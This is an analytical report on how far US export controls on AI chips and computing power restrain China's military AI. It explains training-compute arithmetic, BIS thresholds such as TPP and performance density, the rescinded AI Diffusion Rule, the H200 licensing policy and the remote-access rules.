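# How far export controls on computing power can restrict military AI

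## Training compute, chips and the two kinds of military AI

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. One aim is to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). How far this can work depends on how much computing power military AI needs, which varies enormously between systems.

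A strike drone that recognises vehicles is an example of small-scale military AI. Its camera feeds images to a neural network, which picks out tanks, artillery or trucks. A human operator decides what to attack, and the drone then locks onto the target and flies the last stretch by itself, even if jamming cuts its radio link. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes this sequence and counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use against Russian targets. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, put the networks on Ukraine's drones at millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

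A headquarters assistant is an example of a large military AI system. In August 2025, a PLA unit asked suppliers for a system built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to translate, extract key information, answer questions and draft documents. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found the request among thousands of PLA procurement notices. DeepSeek's full-size models of that period had 685 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. If the unit wanted one of those models, its assistant would have roughly a hundred thousand times as many parameters as the drone's network.

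### Parameters, training and inference

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. During training, a computer shows the model a large body of data and adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the model's errors. Inference is running the finished model on something new, such as a frame of video or a question. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes, and its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Engineers rate a chip by how many operations it performs per second, but they measure a training run by its total number of operations.

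The drone carries a task-specific model, which is trained for one job and usually small. The model runs on an edge processor, a small, low-power chip on board the drone, vehicle or sensor. Russia's V2U strike drone, for example, searches for and selects targets with a Chinese minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin module, according to Hubina (2025) in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives the module's price as $249.

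A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists other definitions, based on the dangers a model could pose or the compute used to train it, and concludes that the term has no agreed meaning. Relative capability seems the right test for a military question, because what matters is the gap between one side's systems and its opponent's. Under this definition, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, as more capable ones appear.

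DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run them. Users don't have to pay for the training run and need only enough hardware for inference, though for the largest models that is still a lot. Cheung and Lau (2025) reported in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy judged DeepSeek's R1 too big for small autonomous platforms and preferred the "more compact" V3. This is odd, because the full versions of R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters. The experts may have been thinking of the long chains of reasoning that R1 writes out before it answers, which use more compute per question.

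### Working out the compute

For language models a short formula gives the approximate training compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Tokens are counted again each time the model goes through the same text. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about two of the six operations occur on the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and about four on the backward pass, when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters.

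Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, at six FLOP per parameter per token, takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula is approximate but works well. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, it gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

Many recent models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, so only those active parameters belong in the formula. *UberWeb* (2026) follows this convention in estimating the training compute of a range of open models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its newer generation, describes a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and 33 trillion training tokens. Counting active parameters gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total by mistake would give 3.2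 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US executive order.

| Model | Parameters used in the formula | Training tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.15 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion active, of 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Worked example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
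| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion active, of 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The DeepSeek figures are somewhat low because they leave out the training DeepSeek did after the main run. Even so, the table shows that a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that is small enough to run on a good laptop, has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters. Training it took about five times as much compute, because Alibaba used 120 times as many tokens.

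The formula does not apply directly to a drone's image detector, which typically uses the same parameters at many points in an image. Even so, training a detector takes far less compute than any run in the table.

Inference needs only the forward pass, so a language model uses about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. For the 70-billion-parameter example, a thousand-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, and it would take about 45 billion such answers for inference to use as much compute as training. One user can therefore run a model with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, provided the machine has enough memory to hold the model. Serving a whole army takes much more compute, as does running small models on large amounts of imagery. In Ukraine, AI analysis of drone video uses so much computing power that the defence ministry's team reserves part of the analysis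 for the hardest footage, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that drew on dozens of interviews.

### Two places to set a limit

Governments took an interest in compute because it seemed to predict what a model could do. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that a language model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. With the paper's exponent of 0.057, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 12 percent, a gain regular enough to plan around. US officials were following this research closely when they drew up the 2022 controls, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). However, the curve describes how well a model predicts text and does not directly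 measure how well it finds a radar site or plans a supply route.

A government can regulate models with a training-compute threshold, which applies a rule, such as a reporting duty or an export ban, to any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports this approach on the grounds that larger training runs produce more capable models, and that more capable models carry greater risks because many of their abilities serve harmful ends as well as useful ones. It advises regulators to update the threshold over time and use other measures alongside it. Such a threshold does not cover anything that happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the European, American and British versions and finds that none places any duty on inference. It also cites four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold, including fine-tuning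 (further training of a smaller existing model) and using more compute for inference.

A government can instead set a chip threshold, which restricts the sale of any chip above a set performance, whatever the buyer plans to run on it. This affects both training and inference, and may affect inference more. DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing R1, and AI Frontiers presumes that it lacked the chips to meet demand.

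The two limits are related because a training run's total compute is the number of chips multiplied by their sustained speed and the running time. Nvidia's H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a large training run. At that speed, 2,000 chips need three months for the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of the worked example. With chips a quarter as fast, a developer needs 8,000 chips or a full year, plus some extra to offset the losses from linking more machines together. A chip threshold by itself makes a training run slower and more expensive but doesn't cap its size. It stops the run only if the buyer cannot get enough of the weaker chips either.

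Chips appeal to governments mainly because they are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast them with data, algorithms and finished models, which people can copy at almost no cost and cannot recall once released. A chip can be in only one place, and while one user occupies it, others cannot use it. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide because they fill data centres that draw a lot of power, though Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a state could put some of these centres underground or inside other industrial sites.

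Outsiders can also estimate chip shipments. In *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. The group equates them to two million H100s, which shows that a chip count means little unless it is weighted by performance.

The supply of advanced AI chips also depends on a small number of companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relied on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and are built only by the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips at the time. Google's TPUs have since reduced Nvidia's dominance in design, but the suppliers are still few enough, and based in friendly enough countries,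 for a government to restrict supply. For example, AI Frontiers reports that pressure from Washington, beginning in 2018, led the Dutch government to block a lithography machine that China would otherwise have received in 2019.

All of this applies to data-centre chips. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, do not expect any single actor to control most of the small chips that run models in phones and other devices, because these chips are widely scattered. They also say that specialised military AI, a small-scale use, probably needs another approach.

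### What it means to depend on a frontier model

A limit on compute hurts a military only to the extent that its tasks depend on what the limit blocks. A task depends most on a frontier model if it fails without one, less if it is done worse, and least if it only costs more. "Without one" here means using the best substitute the same military could get, whether an older model, a smaller one or more staff.

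DeepSeek's own figures illustrate two of the grades. The company trained V4-Flash and V4-Pro on almost the same amount of text, so the gap between them is mostly due to size. The smaller Flash scores lower on tests of factual knowledge, so a staff officer who relied on it would get more wrong answers, and the task would be done worse. On reasoning problems, Flash comes close to Pro if it is allowed to "think" for longer before answering, so the task only takes more chip time and longer to finish. Flash falls behind again on the most complex multi-step jobs, where the model works as an agent.

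It is harder to establish whether limiting compute would make a model fail at a task outright. Gupta and Reddie trace part of Washington's concern about compute to the claim that large models have "emergent abilities", skills that smaller models lack entirely. Some military tasks fit this picture because they are all-or-nothing. For example, an attack on a computer network needs a working exploit, and one that nearly works is of little use.

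A limit on compute has a different effect in each grade. If the task fails without a frontier model, a limit that holds denies the military that capability. If the task is done worse, the harm depends on how much quality the military can give up, which may be a lot for rough translation. If the task only costs more, the limit acts as a tax, and defence ministries are used to paying high prices.

Some military tasks do not require large models. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian defence ministry's team found that several small models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, were much more accurate than one comprehensive model. A military could therefore lose access to frontier models without getting worse at this task.

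The grades apply to tasks, and one system may combine several. The PLA unit that wanted a DeepSeek assistant also listed flight-path analysis and image comparison, which task-specific models might handle as well or better. Needing a frontier model is also different from needing advanced chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which US rules bar from sale to China, to support research with two language models of 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. McFaul and Bresnick rightly cite the request as evidence of the PLA's demand for American hardware, but models of that size were well short of the frontier by then.

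A grade also needs a date, because the model a task requires can change within months. DeepSeek rates V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, as comparable on reasoning to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which OpenAI and Google had released as leading models months earlier. A reasoning task that needed a frontier model at the end of 2025 could, by the middle of 2026, run on a model that is free to download.

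## How the export controls set their limits

The US government limits computing power mainly by controlling chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, keeps a list of controlled goods and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090. A company needs a licence to export these chips to China, and until January 2026 BIS reviewed applications for the leading data-centre chips under a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refused them.

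### How BIS measures a chip

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number it works on. Most AI chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so both bit lengths give roughly the same TPP. If the results differ, the controls use the highest. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

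A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. It stops a buyer from getting round the limit by combining many small, efficient chips to match a large one.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the present thresholds, replacing the original criteria with two simpler paragraphs. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, which have either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers less powerful chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

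| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second × bits | TPP | Performance density | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (data centre) | 989 × 16 | 15,800 | 19 | Controlled |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 661 × 8 | 5,300 | 8.7 | Controlled, with an easier procedure |
| A100 (data centre) | 312 × 16 | 5,000 | 6.0 | Controlled |
| H20 (data centre, for China) | 148 × 16 | 2,400 | 2.9 | Just below the limits |
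| L4 (small data-centre card) | 242 × 8 | 1,900 | 6.6 | Controlled because of its density |
| Jetson AGX Orin (edge processor) | 138 × 8 | 1,100 | not needed | Below the limits |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the limits. Its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 short of the lower threshold, and its density is also slightly too low for the controls to apply. The L4 has a lower TPP than the H20, but its die is only about a third as large, so its density is high enough for 3A090 to cover it.

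3A090 covers a chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres only if its TPP is at least 4,800. For chips that reach that figure, a seller can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which it tells BIS about a planned shipment to China and may go ahead if BIS does not object. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) revised this exception and a companion to it, and allowed certain later transfers inside China without notice.

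Nvidia advertises the Jetson AGX Orin at 275 trillion operations a second, which would give a TPP of 2,200, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a neural network. BIS counts only the full calculation, which halves the TPP. Either way, the chip is exempt because it is not a data-centre product. The cheaper Orin module in Russia's V2U drone is presumably slower. Nvidia's newer Jetson Thor has a TPP of about 4,100, calculated the same way, so it is also exempt, though its successor may not be.

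### From the first rule to the memory controls

The original version of 3A090, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), controlled chips that scored at least 4,800 on what was in effect the TPP scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition was aimed at large clusters, in which thousands of chips work on one model and constantly pass results to each other. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's full processing speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

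Beyond individual chips, the 2022 rule required a licence for many items bound for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within a set volume. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence for certain work that supports advanced chip production in China. BIS justified these controls largely on military grounds, saying that China used advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It also mentioned autonomous military systems.

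The October 2023 rule dropped the data-exchange condition and added a limit on performance density, which ended sales of the A800. BIS repeated its argument about military decisions and also cited electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. That list is broad for a threshold on data-centre chips, because a large cluster may help an engineer design a jammer or a radar, but the finished device could well run on a processor far below the threshold.

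*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, which BIS issued in December 2024, targets the parts and tools that China needs to make its own AI chips. One new control covers high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A language model reads its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes, so inference depends heavily on memory speed, which TPP does not measure. Paragraph 3A090.c therefore sets its limit by the amount of data the memory can move per second per square millimetre. The rule also added more types of chipmaking tools and extended US jurisdiction to some tools made abroad with American technology. Its stated aim was to hinder China's production of advanced chips for future weapons systems and for AI with military uses.

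BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) makes chip factories do some of the checking. A factory must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres, unless BIS trusts the designer or the factory can show otherwise. Without this presumption, a designer could describe its chip as less powerful than it is.

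BIS sometimes restricts a chip without setting a new threshold. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, even though 3A090 did not cover the chip. The government cited the H20's memory and data-exchange speeds and the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, but relented that summer.

### A training-compute threshold that never took effect

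The only US export rule with a general training-compute threshold was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which BIS published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips. It set up a worldwide licensing system, with easy access for close allies and caps for most other countries. It also created an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the parameters of certain AI models, which the rule calls "model weights".

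ECCN 4E091 applied to a model if its developer had trained it with at least 10^26 operations and had not published the weights. BIS exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight ones. At the sustained speed assumed in the previous section, 16,000 H100s would need about six months to perform 10^26 operations. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a tenth as many operations.

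This threshold restricted the export of finished weights, mainly those of American companies, but did not limit what a Chinese company could train at home with the chips it had. A companion provision extended the threshold to weights that developers produced abroad with controlled American chips. BIS was concerned that adversaries could use the strongest models for military purposes, including cyber operations and weapons of mass destruction.

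Companies never had to comply with the rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO, the auditor of the US Congress. On 13 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, and BIS said that it would not enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

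BIS finally removed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) confirms that BIS also removed ECCN 4E091. An investor's newsletter that welcomes the repeal, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), reports that BIS deleted the related provision on weights produced abroad, the licence requirement for weights and the definition of "model weights".

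As of December 2026, no general US export rule depends on how much compute went into training a model. The Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models for a few weeks, but that action concerned particular models. The remaining numerical limits apply to the speed of chips, of data centres and of the memory that serves them.

The European Union's AI Act has a training-compute threshold in force, at 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk", and it gives the developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. But the Act is not an export control, and it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

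### Opening the door to the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, so its TPP is also about 15,800, more than three times the threshold in 3A090.a. Before that announcement, the strongest chip Nvidia could sell in China under the 2023 limits was the H20, whose TPP is less than a sixth of the H200's.

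BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It left 3A090 unchanged, so the H200 still needs a licence. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below the new limits. It seems to have chosen those limits to include the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second.

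Under the new review, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States, and Chinese orders may not delay American ones. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely, and the seller must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so H200 chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, go to the United States first, where they incur a 25 percent tariff.

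BIS justifies the rule on different national security grounds from those of earlier rules, citing "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" and offering no new argument about the PLA. The rule addresses the military mainly in its conditions, which require the exporter to certify that the sale does not break the rules on military uses and users. The earlier rules restricted every buyer in China partly because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing on civilian firms and universities for military technology, which makes it hard to tell a civilian purchase from a military one. The H200 policy assumes that exporters and buyers can tell the two apart well enough.

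Few of the chips approved for sale to China seem to have arrived. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the previous quarter. She said it was no longer shipping any, but gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

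Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to AsiaOne. If an H200 sustains the same speed as an H100, a cluster of that size could complete a training run as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's in about four weeks. The companies are civilian, and the licences depend on their chips staying in civilian use.

### Subsidiaries and rented computers

A Chinese company can use chips without bringing them into China. It can set up a subsidiary abroad and buy them there, or rent time on chips that somebody else owns. BIS dealt with purchases by foreign subsidiaries in 2023 and with rentals only in November 2026.

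Since November 2023 a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The requirement applies wherever the company operates, including at a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to a different part of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it became unclear whether that requirement still applied.

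In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the license requirements for advanced chips extend to entities headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes the guidance as resolving an ambiguity created by the retreat from the Diffusion Rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* stresses that BIS believes the requirement had applied all along. The guidance therefore added no new limit, and the military rationale is still that of the 2023 rule.

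BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing time over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips abroad, even if shipping those chips to it required a licence.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap on 19 November. The rule still does not treat renting computing power as an export, but it requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China or the other D:5 countries. An operator that starts serving such customers after receiving the chips also needs a licence. Operators that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to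 obtain one.

Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million TPP in total across a data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. A cluster of that size would need around eight months for the 70-billion-parameter training run in the previous section, about a year for one the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, and more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The limit therefore has much the same effect as a training-compute threshold might, but indirectly, by making large runs too slow to be worthwhile.

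Export limits constrain inference less than training. A few hundred H100 chips can serve a large model to a great many users, and a customer might also be able to rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected data centres. Splitting the chips up would be awkward for training, where they have to exchange data constantly, but it matters much less for answering separate questions.

A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. A third part makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to overcome the presumption that their products are data-centre AI chips.

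BIS justifies the data-centre limit by saying that this much computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples include weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and cyber-espionage. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show shoppers and social media users, because it does not see the same threat in them. The exemption requires data centres to know what their customers are computing, which is harder to check than a chip's model number.

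### Rules about military users

Besides the chip threshold, BIS has rules based on who will receive an item and how they will use it. The main one, section 744.21 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a licence for a long list of goods if the exporter knows they are for a "military end use" or a "military end user" in China or several other countries. BIS first applied a version of it to China in 2007, covering only military uses. In 2020 it added military users and lengthened the list, saying it aimed to prevent China's military from acquiring American technology through civilian supply chains.

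The export controls define "military end use" and "military end user" broadly. A military end use includes building an item into a weapon, as well as anything that supports the development, production, operation or maintenance of military equipment. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police, government intelligence organisations, and any person or company whose work is meant to support military end uses, which can include a private drone maker.

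These rules cover far less powerful hardware than 3A090 does. The list in section 744.21 includes ECCN 3A991, an entry for ordinary electronics that covers many processors below the AI chip threshold. An American company that knowingly ships edge processors from the United States to a PLA drone unit would therefore need a licence, however low the processors' TPP. Section 744.22, which covers military intelligence organisations, is stricter and applies to every item under US jurisdiction, listed or not. BIS also requires a licence to send some or all American goods to organisations on its Entity List, which includes Chinese military research institutes and their suppliers.

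BIS extended this approach to AI training in May 2025, on the same day it dropped the Diffusion Rule. It warned exporters and cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know a customer will use advanced chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction on behalf of a party in a D:5 country. The warning sets no minimum amount of compute, so in principle it applies to a small task-specific model as much as to a frontier one.

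The weak point is the word "know", which in these regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable. Sellers may not deliberately ignore warning signs, but a distributor who sells a thousand edge processors to a maker of minicomputers may not know that some will end up in strike drones. The chip threshold avoids this problem for data-centre chips, because the seller only has to look up the TPP and the buyer's country. The processors on board drones fall below the threshold, so the US government has to rely on what sellers know about their customers.

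## The case that limits on compute restrain military AI

The chip threshold applies to every buyer in China, from PLA laboratories to shopping websites. Its supporters think that nothing narrower would slow the PLA. They include Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it wrote the 2022 rule; Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official who now advises CSIS; and McFaul and Bresnick, who study the PLA at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Put together, their argument runs as follows:

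1. Military advantage will come increasingly from AI, and especially from general-purpose models.
2. Building and running those models takes a great deal of compute.
3. In China, civilian companies build the best models and the PLA adopts them.
4. Because of military-civil fusion, the United States cannot supply the civilian companies without also helping the PLA.
5. The United States should therefore limit the compute available to the whole country.

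### AI, compute and military advantage

Estevez came to BIS after a long career as a defence official, during which he spent time buying weapons. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he predicts that AI will drive future military operations through autonomy, faster command and control, and faster logistics. He never wants US forces to enter "a fair fight", and he compares access to the best chips to having better radar.

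China's military leaders seem to expect as much from AI. According to CSIS's *China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, they rank it with mechanisation and the spread of computers as a revolution in warfare. CSET's *China’s Military AI Wish List* suggests that, more specifically, the PLA hopes decision-support systems, software that gathers and ranks information for commanders, will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. All this evidence concerns what the two sides expect from AI, so it is weaker than evidence of results in combat.

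The case for limiting compute also has to concern AI that needs a lot of it, but officials have not always chosen examples of such AI. When Estevez explained the new rule in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he mentioned the best sensors, seekers and precision-guided weapons. A seeker, the part of a missile that finds the target, does not run on data-centre chips. The rule's restrictions on chipmaking equipment could matter more, since they make it harder for Chinese factories to produce advanced processors of any size.

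Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* that fusing data from many sensors, running language models and supporting commanders' decisions all require advanced compute. He concedes that computer vision often does not, and that stricter controls would therefore not endanger China's military AI "across the board".

The historian Chris Miller says in ChinaTalk's *H20 Drama* that advanced AI has needed lots of advanced computing. Allen's military example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to speed up its adoption of AI. He recalls in CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* that the Pentagon's existing computers could not handle modern AI, so Maven had to build its own infrastructure. Maven's budget eventually passed $250 million a year, and a significant share went to AI computing.

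Maven's early work was finding objects in drone video, which fairly small models could do. The work needed many chips because there was so much video. The example therefore supports the view that armies need a lot of compute, but not the view that they need frontier models.

### Why the limit covers the whole country

Before 2022, the US government tried limiting its chip restrictions to the Chinese military. In 2015 it blocked Intel from selling high-end Xeon processors to military supercomputing centres such as the National University of Defense Technology. According to Allen in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, direct sales stopped, but shell companies kept buying the chips, and the university built them into new supercomputers. He concludes that only a country-wide limit could keep such chips from the PLA. *How Buying Nvidia H200 Chips Could Boost China's AI Power*,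 by Wu and Gorin, quotes Janet Egan of the think tank CNAS, who similarly says of the H200 that it is "virtually impossible" to prevent the military use of advanced chips.

McFaul and Bresnick have a stronger argument, because it does not depend on shell companies or smuggling. As far as they know, commercial laboratories rather than the Chinese government develop China's most capable models. The laboratories trained many of these models on American-designed chips, and PLA units ask suppliers for systems built on the models. Slowing the laboratories should therefore slow the PLA too. Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026) quotes Estevez making a similar point, that security officials worry about "the outcome of those chips", meaning AI that is useful to the military.

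Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has objected that, for security reasons, the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. Even if he is right, the PLA can use a model that a Chinese company trained on them. The conditions on H200 licences do not prevent this if the company publishes the model, because anyone, including the PLA, can then download it.

A country-wide limit also harms people who have nothing to do with the PLA. At the CNAS event, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked Estevez whether he had weighed the damage to China's economy, which might exceed the damage to its military. Estevez replied that it could be a consideration but that national security would outweigh it. He added that the rule covered only the highest-end chips and left China free to make the older kinds used in car airbags.

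### How many copies a military can run

A shortage of chips may also restrict how widely the PLA can use a model it already has. Bresnick thinks a shortage could hold back the PLA's plans to use AI across all its domains and missions. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) quotes a vice-president at the Chinese internet company Tencent who called limited computing resources the "most severe problem". He expected tighter US controls to widen the gap with the United States in AI adoption, at least in the short term. But he was talking about the whole economy, and an army might need far less computing power.

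If 10,000 officers used DeepSeek-V4-Pro at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second, they would need roughly 10,000 × 50 × 2 × (4.9 × 10^10) = 4.9 × 10^16 operations a second, at two operations per active parameter per token. That is about what 120 H100s sustain in training. Chips usually run less efficiently in inference, so the real number might be 500, a twentieth of the number of H200s that several Chinese internet companies each hold.

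If the PLA instead wanted a million software agents to watch sensors and draft plans around the clock, it would need about 50,000 chips, and a national shortage would start to matter. The claim about copies is therefore much stronger for a military that wants to automate on a huge scale than for one that wants assistants for its staff officers.

### Weapons simulation

AI chips are also good at simulating physical processes because they do many calculations in parallel. Allen gives simulations of hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons as examples. The Bureau of Industry and Security named both in its 2022 rule, along with the analysis of battlefield effects.

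These simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, while 16 bits or fewer are enough for AI models. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so about 1,500 of them would reach the speed BIS uses to define a supercomputer. The H20 performs about one trillion. It has nearly a seventh of the H100's TPP but less than a sixtieth of its 64-bit speed, so TPP is a poor guide to a chip's value for weapons design.

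The use of supercomputers for simulation would be a reason to limit them even if AI made no difference in war, so it cannot support the claim that the limits restrain military AI.

### The armed forces of the 2030s

The US export controls of December 2024 covered high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools. In Defense Priorities' *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024), Jennifer Kavanagh, the think tank's director of military analysis, suggests that they target AI that could process large amounts of information quickly, shorten response times in battle and speed up weapons development. She says the controls will not stop technologies on track for 2027, the year by which US intelligence agencies believe Xi Jinping wants the PLA to be ready for an operation against Taiwan, and that the main target is "probably capabilities that would be ready in 2035".

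Kavanagh inferred the date, but it is plausible because restrictions on chipmaking tools take years to affect the supply of chips, and a new weapon takes years to develop.

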